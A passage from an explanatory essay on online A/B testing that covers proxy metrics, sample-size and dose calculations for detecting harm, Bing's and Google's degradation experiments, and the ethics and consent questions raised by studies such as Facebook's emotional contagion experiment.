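Participants also named cases in which the autosurrogate does badly. A week of data contains few travel bookings, so a booking site needs earlier signs of interest. Early revenue can mislead when a company earns more now by annoying people who will leave later. New products and radical redesigns are also difficult. Most participants judged a proxy by whether it leads to the same decision as the target metric. A proxy can do this even if it gets the size of the effect wrong.

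### Sensitivity, alignment and the size of the test

An autosurrogate, the short-run version of the target metric, may be trustworthy but rarely show a significant change. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google, where the target was daily active users. It measured each metric's sensitivity (how often it changed significantly) and alignment (how closely its effects followed the later effects on the target). The autosurrogate had the best alignment of the 70 metrics and the worst sensitivity. In general, more sensitive metrics had worse alignment.

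Zito and colleagues then combined several metrics into one proxy and tried it on over 500 later experiments. The proxy changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-run target. When the effect on the target was significant in the last week of a 30-day test, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-run target. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction from the target in these experiments, although the researchers have seen that happen elsewhere, in under 1% of cases. Because the tests lasted only 30 days, the results provide little evidence about effects that take months to appear.

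Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put sensitivity and alignment into a single formula. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the target, which works out as

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the metric it stands in for. The best proxy depends on the size of the test, because the noise variance shrinks as the test grows. Suppose clicks have an alignment of 0.6 and return visits 0.9. In a small test, the noise variance is 0.2 times the variance of true effects for clicks and 8 times for return visits, so clicks are the better proxy. In a test with 20 times as many users, these ratios fall to 0.01 and 0.4, and return visits become the better proxy.

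| Metric | Alignment | Quality in the small test | Quality in the large test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The better guide changes from clicks in the small test to return visits in the large one. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) combines a proxy with the target outcome, using weights that depend on the size of the test. In 15 Netflix tests, the proxy was clicks and the target outcome was plays. With fewer than about two million users per group, the best decision rule used only clicks. The weight on clicks was 52% at five million users per group, and the weight on plays was about 90% at 25 million.

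Chou's simulations also show that a team relying on the proxy alone would launch more than 5% of the changes that had no true effect on the target, exceeding the error rate the test was meant to allow. Unless the proxy was perfectly aligned with the target, the error rate rose as the tests got larger, because a large test can detect a tiny real increase in clicks even when it does nothing for plays. Zito and colleagues advise teams to try a larger, longer or better-targeted test on the real target before they build a proxy.

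### Does the noise help?

*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) challenges the practice of removing shared noise. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, accepts that subtracting this noise gives better estimates of how true effects are related. But the paper argues that a team choosing a proxy mainly needs to rank the candidates correctly, and that a less biased estimate can produce a worse ranking.

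Provenzano gives a worked example with two candidates. Metric A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the target's, and metric B's have 0.8, so A is better. Noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting exactly that noise brings them back to 1.0 and 0.8. This shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments. To rank A first as reliably as before, the team would need 16 times as many experiments.

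The example works because the better metric also has more shared noise. Provenzano tested whether this was generally true in 262 experiments with 69 candidate proxies, using profit during the test and the following four weeks as the target. To measure alignment without shared noise, Provenzano used the splitting method, taking the proxy's effect from one half of the customers and the target's effect from the other. Ranking the candidates by shared noise alone gave a similar order to ranking them by this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean identical orders).

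In simulations based on the same data, uncorrected correlations ranked a random pair of candidate proxies correctly 82% of the time. Subtracting the shared noise using Bibaut and colleagues' method lowered this to 73%. A milder correction, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy, reached 85%. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulations, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%, lower than that of nearly all the corrections.

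The evidence comes from one archive, which is weak for this purpose because only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects reflected true differences between experiments, and the confidence interval for that figure includes zero. Most of the 69 candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50, with an interval that also includes zero. On experiments kept back for checking, the methods ranked in roughly the order the simulation had predicted, but none of the differences between them was significant.

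Both sides may be right about their own data. Bibaut and colleagues tested their correction in simulations where, by Provenzano's reconstruction, at least 97% of the variation in the target's measured effects was real. Subtraction eventually performs better in Provenzano's simulations too, given enough experiments and a precisely measured target.

Leaving the noise in is risky for a team worried about harm when users who click more also buy more, but clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. In this case, which prompted the corrections, the noise will push clicks up the ranking. Provenzano recommends that companies run the split-half check on their own data before deciding. The check is also useful for judging a proxy the team has already chosen. In the Zalando data, using the same customers to make a decision and measure its payoff raised the uncorrected method's score from 0.249 to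 0.562.

### Checking groups of users separately

A proxy that works on average may still mislead for some users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes checking for this with a "fragility rate", the share of user groups across experiments in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction from the experiment's overall long-run effect. For the best proxies, the rate was 13% in a set of advertising data and 68% in data from a short-video app, where users were grouped by how active they were.

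Despite that difference, the proxies led to the right launch decision in all 50 advertising experiments and in 97% of the 30 video experiments. These were simulated tests that Amudala built from public data, and the decisions were easy, because launching every change would have scored just as well. A high fragility rate is also hard to interpret. Effects measured in small groups often have the wrong sign by chance. And since the method compares each group with the overall long-run effect, it doesn't show whether the long-run effect in that group was negative. The check is a reasonable prompt to look more closely at new or heavy users, but it doesn't identify who was harmed.

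### Activity and revenue as the standard

All these methods evaluate a proxy by how well it predicts the target metric, usually activity or revenue. Zito and colleagues say a metric should ideally move with long-run improvement in the user's experience, but they use daily active users because evidence of such improvement is hard to get. Provenzano's target was profit, and the target in the 18-month study was revenue.

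In *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024) scored metrics at the Indian short-video company ShareChat on three kinds of error: false alarms in tests of two identical versions, missed effects, and significant movements in the wrong direction. To count wrong directions, they needed past experiments in which they knew which version was better. They typically knew because the target metric, such as growth or revenue, or a guardrail metric had improved significantly. In those experiments, time spent on the app never moved significantly in the wrong direction. This is good evidence that time spent moves with the company's goals, but not that it moves with users' welfare.

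The archive contains no record of how users fared, so a better model or a larger archive can't close this gap. The man with the headache had a bad night, but a proxy that predicted retention perfectly would count it as a success because he came back in the morning.

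## Working out how strong a treatment must be to show harm

Even a reliable metric can miss a harmful change. Users differ greatly, and most changes alter their behaviour only slightly, so chance differences between the treatment and control groups can hide the effect. A team can make the effect easier to detect by enrolling more people or making the treatment stronger, and a short formula shows how much each would help.

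### The number of users a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a test needs roughly this many users in each group:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a test needs about 16 × variance / effect² users in each group. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the effect is the true difference between the two groups' averages. Najmi derives the general version of this rule in *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*. With n users in each group, the measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2 × variance / n), called the standard error. Analysts usually call a result significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, only about half of all tests would reach significance, because measured differences fall on both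 sides of the true one. Raising the share to 80% requires a true effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives 15.7 × variance / effect², which analysts round to 16.

Solving the same formula for the effect gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with 80% probability. It equals 4 × standard deviation / √n.

Some differences are easy to detect. American men are about five inches taller than American women, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of about three inches. Najmi calculates that eight men and eight women are enough to detect the difference with 90% power. Online metrics are much noisier relative to the effects that companies care about. In another of Najmi's examples, 5% of visits to a news site lead to a comment. To detect a relative change of 1%, from 5% to 5.05%, the site would need about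 3 million visits in each group.

Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of users needed to detect it. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that Bing can detect a 5.4% change in sessions per user with 4,700 users in each group. But most successful changes at Bing improve key metrics by only 0.1% to 1%. A 0.1% change is 54 times smaller than a 5.4% change, so detecting it takes 54² = 2,916 times as many users, or about 13.7 million in each group.

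Dilution shrinks small effects further, because the average includes people who never encounter the change. If a change reaches one user in ten, detecting its harm takes 100 times as many users as it would if the change did the same harm to everyone.

A larger dose reduces the number of users a test needs. If the response is linear, so that twice the dose does twice the harm, multiplying the dose by k divides the required number of users by k². A test that needs 10 million users per group at the planned dose needs only 100,000 at ten times the dose. The team can then divide the measured harm by ten to estimate the harm at the planned dose.

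That division is safe only if the response is linear. *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation* (Cunningham, 2023) suggests tuning a ranking algorithm by giving a third of users a slightly higher value of some setting and another third a slightly lower one, then widening the gap until the results differ significantly. It also points out that small departures from the current value do little harm when that value is already close to the best one. Near the best value, the loss grows roughly with the square of the departure, so a tenfold dose does about 100 times the harm. Dividing by ten would then make the planned change look ten times as harmful as it is.

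Harm can also level off as the dose increases. Someone who has already given up waiting for a page isn't much worse off if it takes another second, so scaling down the effect of a large dose would understate the harm from a small one. A team needs at least two doses, plus a control group, to see whether harm is proportional to the dose.

### Bing's deliberately worse ranking

In early 2011, Bing gave some of its American users worse search results for 47 days. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes the experiment, which enrolled 2.2 million people. About half received results from an older ranking program with a less sophisticated model.

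The older program scored about three points lower on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of ranking quality. Judges grade each result, and the analyst divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of one more than the result's position, so that results near the top count for more. Some versions also give extra weight to high grades. The analyst then divides the sum of these numbers by the sum for the best possible order, which gives a score between 0 and 1, often multiplied by 100.

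Suppose three results have grades of 3, 2 and 0. In that order, the total is 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26, the highest possible. With the top two swapped, it is 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 0/2 = 3.89. The NDCG of the swapped list is 3.89/4.26, or about 91 points out of 100.

Almost every query in the Bing experiment returned a different top ten, but many popular queries kept the same top three or top five results, which get most of the clicks. Results for other queries were much worse. People who searched for "yahoo email" saw Yahoo's home page first, followed by an eHow article and a Wikipedia page.

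Some signals changed on the first day. People in the treatment group made 3.66 distinct queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group. The share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds also fell. Both changes are what we would expect if people had to work harder to find what they wanted.

Sessions per user, which Bing relied on to measure whether people were coming back, rose for the first three days and then began to fall. The decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant, even though Song and colleagues used all the data collected since the start of the test. The early rise may have come from people returning to searches that had failed. Song and colleagues advise teams not to celebrate good results in the first few days and to run such tests for at least two weeks.

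Over the whole experiment, people in the treatment group used Bing on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the control group. If the ranking made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). The time between a person's first and last active day was about 11 days in both groups, so there was no sign that more of the people who got the worse results had left for good.

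### Harm a tenth as large

The published figures are enough to estimate how many users Bing would have needed to detect a smaller loss, although Song and colleagues don't make this calculation themselves. A p-value of 0.004 corresponds to a difference of about 2.88 standard errors, so the standard error was about 0.015/2.88 = 0.0052 days. With 1.1 million people in each group, this implies a standard deviation of about 3.86 days. The formula then gives

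n = 16 × 3.86² / 0.015² ≈ 1.06 million users per group

Bing's experiment was therefore barely large enough to detect the effect it measured. If the loss had been a tenth as large, or 0.0015 days, the test would have needed about 106 million users per group. Song and colleagues rescaled their absolute figures to protect company data, but this changes the effect and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the number of users needed stays the same.

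The estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the loss is wide, from about 0.005 to 0.025 days. A test would need 10 million users per group to detect a loss at the low end of that range, and 0.4 million to detect one at the high end.

A loss a tenth as large is realistic. If the response is linear, it corresponds to a fall of 0.3 NDCG points, and two of the five pairs of rankings that Radlinski and Craswell took from ordinary product development differed by less than 0.2 points on similar measures. Interleaving can show which of two such rankings people prefer, but not whether the worse one makes them come back less often.

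Song and colleagues also report much larger effects for what they call affected users. After the experiment, they picked out about 450 queries for which judges had rated the treatment group's top three results at least 0.6 lower on the 0-to-1 NDCG scale. They then selected 5,134 people from the treatment group and 5,287 from the control group who first made one of these queries after the third week. In the treatment group, sessions per user fell by about 5% within a few days and by as much as 20% on the worst day.

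These figures are weaker evidence than the small difference in active days. Song and colleagues tried several cut-offs but reported results only for 0.6. They also selected people by what they searched for three weeks into the experiment, when the treatment could already have influenced who was still making such queries, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two selected groups were alike. The 20% figure is also the largest of many noisy daily values. Sessions per user were not significantly lower among people who had made more than two of the damaged queries than among those who had made one or two, although the first group might be expected to suffer most. The subgroup supports the idea that a minority of users bore most of the harm, but it doesn't give a trustworthy estimate of how much.

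### Slower pages at several doses

Delays make it easier to study dose, because engineers can set their length in milliseconds. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes tests in which Google's servers paused before sending all or part of a results page.

| Delay | When the server paused | Weeks | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Before sending anything | 4 | None reported |
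| 100 ms | Before sending anything | 4 | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | After the page header | 6 | −0.29% |
| 200 ms | After the ads | 4 | −0.30% |
| 400 ms | After the page header | 6 | −0.59% |

When Google doubled the delay after the header from 200 to 400 milliseconds, the loss also doubled, so detecting the larger loss would take about a quarter as many users. If the loss also scales linearly at shorter delays, the 100-millisecond result implies a loss of about 0.10% at 50 milliseconds, which would take four times as many users to detect as the loss at 100. Finding no effect at 50 milliseconds is therefore poor evidence that such a delay is harmless.

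The losses also grew over time. Among people who took part from the beginning, the 200-millisecond delay reduced searches by 0.22% in the first three weeks and by 0.36% in the next three. For the 400-millisecond delay, the loss grew from 0.44% to 0.74%. Over the five weeks after Google removed that delay, the same people still made 0.21% fewer searches than the control group.

Bing ran a similar test for two weeks, slowing its pages by 100 milliseconds for 10% of users and by 250 milliseconds for another 10%. According to Kohavi and colleagues, each 100 milliseconds of delay reduced revenue by about 0.6%. They tried several delays and found that the effect was close to linear.

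The relationship is no longer linear at much larger doses. In 2009, a Bing engineer presented results for delays of up to two seconds. WPO Stats' *Performance studies related to "2009"* lists revenue losses of 2.8% for a one-second delay and 4.3% for two seconds. Perspectives' *The Cost of Latency* also reports that queries per user fell by 1.8% at two seconds. If Bing had tested only the two-second delay and halved the loss, it would have predicted a 2.15% fall in revenue for one second, almost a quarter less than the measured 2.8%.

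A dose-response curve can also go out of date. Stubbornella's *The Year of Business Metrics* reports, from the same 2009 talk, a revenue loss of 1.2% for a half-second delay. Bing's later estimate of 0.6% per 100 milliseconds implies a loss of about 3% for the same delay. Kohavi and colleagues warn that a slowdown test measures the effect of delay only for the site's current speed and audience.

Milliseconds are also an imperfect measure of what users experience. When Bing delayed only the right-hand side of the page by 250 milliseconds, Kohavi and colleagues detected no effect on key metrics among almost 20 million users. People were probably looking at the main results, which arrived on time.

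Making a treatment stronger can also change things the experiment was not meant to test. Google once showed a test group thirty results per page instead of ten, and traffic and revenue from that group fell by 20%. Marissa Mayer, then at Google, blamed the extra half second the page took to load. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a half-second delay would reduce revenue by only about 3%, and suspect that the ratio of ads to ordinary results mattered more. When Bing showed twenty results instead of ten, adding one more ad made up the lost revenue, even though it slowed the page a little further.

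One strong experiment can make harm easier to detect in many later ones. In their textbook, Kohavi and colleagues recommend loading time as a guardrail metric, because slowdown experiments at several companies have shown that speed matters. In 2017, every tenth of a second of loading time was worth $18 million a year to Bing. Once a company knows roughly what a delay costs, teams can check whether a new feature slows the page, which is much easier than detecting a tiny fall in visits. They can also estimate how much of a feature's effect comes from slow code that engineers could fix.

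### Metrics that move the wrong way

Brutlag and *Speed Matters*, Google Research's post about the tests, both assume that, all else being equal, people who search more are more satisfied. This assumption gives sensible answers for delays, since people searched less when pages were slower, but it fails for bad results, which can make people search more. Bing's bug raised distinct queries per user by more than 10%, and the deliberately worse ranking raised queries per session from the first day.

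A larger dose can't correct this. Suppose each unit of dose does an amount of harm h, and each unit of harm changes the metric by a. At dose k,

measured effect = a × h × k + noise

Increasing k makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise, but it doesn't change a. A team that expects harm to lower the metric is assuming that a is negative. If a is positive, a tenfold dose produces a rise ten times as large, and the team becomes more confident that a harmful change is good. If a is zero, the metric won't show the harm at any dose.

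Running an experiment for longer can sometimes help show harm. In Bing's experiment, the effect on sessions per user changed sign after a few days. An even worse ranking would probably have made the early rise larger, so a team that stopped after three days could have been more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Revenue at Google may be a metric that barely responds to harm. According to The Star's *Does Google's monopoly impact search results* (2024), a US judge, Amit Mehta, cited a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue if it slashed the quality of its results. He treated this as proof of monopoly power. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary, describes the finding in similar terms. If Google was right, a team there that used revenue as its guardrail could make search much worse without triggering it, because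 people who see no good alternative would keep searching and clicking ads.

Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who says he set up the experiments, disputes the idea that quality hardly matters. In posts that Search Engine Roundtable quoted in May 2025, he wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse. He also argued that a weak correlation between quality scores and growth mostly reflects noise in both measures. But he said he never learned the effect on ad revenue, because Google keeps its search and advertising teams separate. Worse results could lead people to do less with Google while leaving its revenue almost unchanged.

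A strong treatment can still help a team discover that a metric moves the wrong way, provided the team has separate evidence that the treatment is harmful. Judges had rated Bing's older ranking as worse, so the early rise in sessions couldn't be a sign that people liked it. The share of successful queries also fell at once, which was another warning sign. But a team that had no ratings and counted only queries and sessions would have thought the treatment was succeeding for a few days. The result may not apply to other kinds of harm, because a metric that falls when rankings get worse could still rise when a service promotes clickbait.

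### Alternatives to a larger dose

The simplest alternative is to enrol more people, which avoids extrapolating from one dose to another. But a company has a limited number of users to share among all its experiments.

Running the test for longer often helps less than teams expect, because the same people keep coming back. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, compared confidence intervals across 500 experiments at YouTube. After 14 days, the interval for daily active users was on average only 24% narrower than after one day. For crashes it was 58% narrower, and with a fresh group of users every day it would have been about 73% narrower. Li and Yu explain the differences with a formula:

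width after T days / width after one day = √(1/T + ρ × (T − 1)/T)

Here ρ is the correlation between the same person's activity on different days. A 24% narrowing implies a ρ of about 0.55 for daily active users. With that ρ, even a test of unlimited length would narrow the interval by only about 26%. For this metric, running for 14 days instead of one narrows the interval about as much as enrolling 1.7 times as many people.

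The formula assumes that the effect stays constant, but harm sometimes builds up, which is another reason a longer test can detect it with fewer users. The loss from Google's 200-millisecond delay was about 1.6 times as large in the second three weeks as in the first. That increase would reduce the required number of users by a factor of about 2.7.

Variance reduction removes some of the noise by adjusting for the difference between heavy and light users. A person who visited every day before the experiment is likely to visit often during it, so the analyst can use earlier activity to make the adjustment. This multiplies the required number of users by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a person's activity before and during the test. With a correlation of 0.7, the test needs about half as many users, and with 0.9 it needs about a fifth. The method does little for new users, who have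 no history.

Capping extreme values can also reduce noise. When Bing counted no more than $10 of revenue per user per week, it could detect a change 30% smaller with the same number of people. But a capped metric can miss harm to the heaviest spenders.

Restricting the analysis to people who encountered the change, or would have encountered it in the control group, removes the dilution. If a change reaches one user in ten, the test needs a tenth as many people as an analysis of everyone. Bing used this approach when it blocked malicious software that inserted extra ads into its pages. The test covered 3.8 million people whose computers had software altering the page. All of Bing's key metrics improved, including sessions per user, which revealed the existing harm without Bing having to make the service worse.

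The team must identify the exposed people in the same way in both groups, which is easy to get wrong. LinkedIn once tested a new contacts page only on users who were not on a certain list. A bug added anyone who saw the new page to that list, which removed them from the experiment. People in the treatment group therefore seemed to disappear after one visit, and engagement appeared to fall.

A holdout, which withholds many changes from a random group of users, can reveal harm that builds up across launches. If ten changes each do the same small amount of harm, the combined effect is ten times as large, and the company needs a hundredth as many users to detect it. Najmi's general formula also shows that a holdout compared with a vastly larger group needs only about half as many users as each group in an equal split, because the larger group's average has almost no noise. But the result doesn't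 show which change was responsible, and a few good changes can hide the harm from bad ones. The company also learns of the harm only after it has launched all the changes.

The methods differ greatly in how much they could help. The table compares them for a loss of 0.0015 active days per user, a tenth of the loss in Bing's experiment, with the same standard deviation as before.

| Method | Assumption | Users per group |
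|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | No adjustment | 106 million |
| Adjusting for past activity | Correlation of 0.7 | 54 million |
| Analysing exposed users only | One user in ten encounters the change | 10.6 million, including 1.06 million exposed |
| Holdout from ten changes | Each does the same harm | 1.06 million, in an equal split |
| Tenfold dose | Linear response | 1.06 million |

Teams can combine these methods. If a change reaches one user in ten and past activity has a correlation of 0.9 with activity during the test, each group would need about 2 million people, of whom 200,000 would encounter the change. The biggest services could run a test that large without an aggressive treatment, but smaller ones might not be able to.

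### Ruling harm out

Many teams launch a change if a metric improves significantly and no guardrail gets significantly worse. Cunningham criticises a rule of this kind in Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook because it can approve changes that look harmful overall. Suppose a team cares equally about two metrics. One rises by 0.5%, with a margin of error of 0.2 points, and the other falls by 1%, with a margin of 1.2 points. Only the rise is significant, so the team launches the change even though its best estimate is a net loss. A harmful change passes more easily when the guardrail is noisier.

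A non-significant result may be only weak evidence that a change is harmless. On Bing's figures, a test with 1.06 million users per group would detect a loss of 0.015 active days 80% of the time, but a loss half as large only about 29% of the time. With a loss of 0.0015 active days, about 6% of tests would be significant, barely more than the 5% expected if the change did nothing. About one in five of that 6% would wrongly indicate an improvement.

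To show that a change is acceptable, a team has to rule out harm of a particular size, as Spotify does with podcast minutes. Statisticians call the largest tolerable loss the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 0.25%, the whole confidence interval must lie above −0.25%. Suppose the estimated effect is −0.1%, with a confidence interval from −0.4% to +0.2%. The change would pass an ordinary guardrail because the result is not significant, but it fails the stricter rule because the data are compatible with a loss of 0.4%.

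A team that runs too small a test will then usually fail to get its change approved, whereas under the ordinary rule a small test makes approval easier. If a change has no effect on the metric, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = 16 × variance / margin²

users in each group. If the change does harm equal to half the margin, the test needs four times as many. A margin can't make up for missing data. Najmi mentions a medical study widely taken to show that happiness doesn't directly affect mortality, in which the interval for deaths from all causes ran from −6% to +1%. An online experiment with an interval several points wide, Najmi notes, would be too small to establish that a change had no meaningful effect.

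The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and small allowances add up. A team that launches ten changes, each with a margin of 0.25%, could lose up to about 2.5% without breaking its rule. A change can also pass while doing statistically significant harm if the harm is smaller than the margin.

A team can combine a margin with a larger dose. To rule out a loss of 0.0015 active days from a planned change, it could test a version ten times as strong and require the loss to be smaller than 0.015 days. If the stronger version is harmless, about 1.06 million users per group would usually be enough to show that the loss is below this margin, instead of the 106 million needed to test the planned change directly. This works if harm grows in proportion to the dose, or faster. If harm levels off, as Bing's revenue losses did between one and two seconds of delay, the planned change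 does more than a tenth of the stronger version's harm, and the team could approve a larger loss than it intended.

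## Deciding whether a harmful treatment may be run

An aggressive treatment needs fewer people, but only because it harms each of them more. If Bing's worse ranking had bothered nobody, the company would have learned very little from it. A team that suspects a change is harmful could test a strong version on a few people or the planned version on very many. It could also launch the change without knowing whether it does harm, or drop it and perhaps lose something users would have liked.

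### Versions that could go to everyone

Kaufman (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, argues that if it would be fine to give everyone version A, and also fine to give everyone version B, it is fine to assign the two at random and compare them. Organisations do this constantly, and most never ask for consent. UPS, for instance, experimented with delivery routes and found that avoiding left turns was more efficient. Kaufman argues that notorious experiments, such as the one in which doctors left syphilis untreated, were wrong because of what the experimenters did to people, and that doing the same thing without collecting data would have been just as wrong.

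The rule allows some deliberately worse versions, because it depends on what a company may do rather than what it would choose to do. No company would want to give everybody a search engine that takes an extra tenth of a second, but doing so would wrong nobody. The same goes for the older ranking program in Bing's experiment, since a company that had never built a better one could have used it without wronging anyone.

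Other treatments, such as a feed chosen to make people miserable or health advice the company knows to be false, fail the test because it would be wrong to give them to everyone. Kaufman would still require experimenters to get approval and informed consent before hurting people or breaking a duty to them. It is hard to decide when a worse service counts as hurting people. A bad search ranking usually wastes a few seconds, but it could be dangerous for someone trying to find out what to do about an overdose, and the same treatment group may include both kinds of search.

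Medical researchers often apply a stricter standard called equipoise, under which they assign patients at random only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. A test of two shades of blue would usually meet this standard, but a degradation experiment does not, because the team already knows which version is worse and only wants to measure how much worse. Equipoise makes most sense when the stakes are high and patients depend on their doctors. It seems too strict for a 100-millisecond delay, but a team that sets it aside needs some other reason to think the harm is acceptable.

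### Objections to experiments and to bad versions

Companies sometimes blame public anger about experiments on an irrational dislike of experimenting. There is some evidence for such a dislike. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections. Some read that he would print safety precautions on doctors' badges, some that he would put them on posters, and some that he would randomly assign patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

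The pattern held in six of seven further scenarios outside hospitals, and among healthcare workers. In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained about the lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy, even though none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that averages can make people seem to dislike experiments even if nobody does. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert will each draw objections from 30% of people, but 60% will object to receiving one of the two at random. The fair comparison is between the experiment and the policy each person likes least. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option,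 so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated ratings of the less-liked policy by pairing participants. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiments scored 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than the policy each person liked less. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, but 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options.

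Later work has not settled how general the dislike of experiments is. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* announced in 2023 that its researchers had refuted the finding by changing the wording and setup and including more countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct replication succeeded and that the six altered versions changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed American clinicians and laypeople about medical scenarios. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the trial below both treatments, while 6% to 35% rated it above both.

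People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a scheme to replace poor households' old refrigerators. Only 39% picked an experiment as the most morally appropriate option, but 61% of another group said they would choose it. When the choice could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. But these participants could later earn money by predicting the results, so they had more reason than most of the public to want good data.

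Nearly all this research concerns options that people find acceptable, so it is a poor defence of a deliberately worse version. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) comes closer to that case, with six studies of corporate experiments. People who found a policy unacceptable also found an experiment containing it unacceptable, though less so than imposing it on everyone. Meyer and colleagues accept that many ethicists would reject a trial in which one treatment is known to be worse. A company that makes its service worse on purpose should expect people to object to the worse service, and can't attribute their objections to a prejudice against randomisation.

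### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known public dispute concerns an experiment that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014) tested whether the emotions in people's feeds affected what they wrote. The experiment covered 689,003 people who used the site in English. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each had a control group whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

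Each time a user loaded the feed, a post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. The post stayed on the page of the friend who wrote it. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the negative share fell by 0.07 points and the positive share rose by 0.06. Both decreases were about 0.02 standard deviations. People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones.

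Word counts are a proxy for how users feel. Kramer and colleagues cite evidence that these counts correlate with well-being, but someone might write less cheerfully because their friends seem subdued, without feeling any worse. The study is therefore weak evidence that the average user suffered. It also doesn't rule out serious distress in a few people, because the average effect could be tiny even if they were badly affected. The only entry requirement the paper mentions is using Facebook in English, so people with depression could have been in the group that saw fewer happy posts.

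The reaction was much larger than the measured effect. The privacy group EPIC (2014) complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Facebook had "purposefully messed with people's minds." Kopytoff (2014) reported that Britain's data regulator was investigating, and that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, had apologised for how the company communicated the study. Facebook's chief technology officer later admitted that the company had been "unprepared" for the response and should have done things differently, according to Research Live's *Facebook admits research mistakes*. In October 2014 the company announced revised research guidelines.

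### Consent and review

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that US policy on human research normally calls for informed consent and a chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow that policy. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

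The law professor James Grimmelmann has warned of "IRB laundering", in which academics avoid their institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people, by working with a company that doesn't need IRB approval. He argues that existing rules, review boards and journals could prevent this. But companies publish almost none of their tests, and journals have no influence over the unpublished ones.

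Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten argues in Princeton CITP's *On the Ethics of A/B Testing* that the need for consent depends on the amount of risk. A company needs no consent to test shades of blue, and no consent could justify a test that might incite ethnic violence. Between these extremes, low-risk tests can rely on implied consent, where people know a service runs such tests and use it anyway. Riskier tests need explicit consent to the particular experiment.

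Implied consent is weak because many users don't know about the tests, and some can't realistically leave, for example because their employer requires the service. A company can't tell which users these are, so a random sample will include people who haven't consented in any meaningful sense. Degradation experiments make the lack of awareness worse, because someone who knows that websites test improvements may not know that they also deliberately make the service worse for some users.

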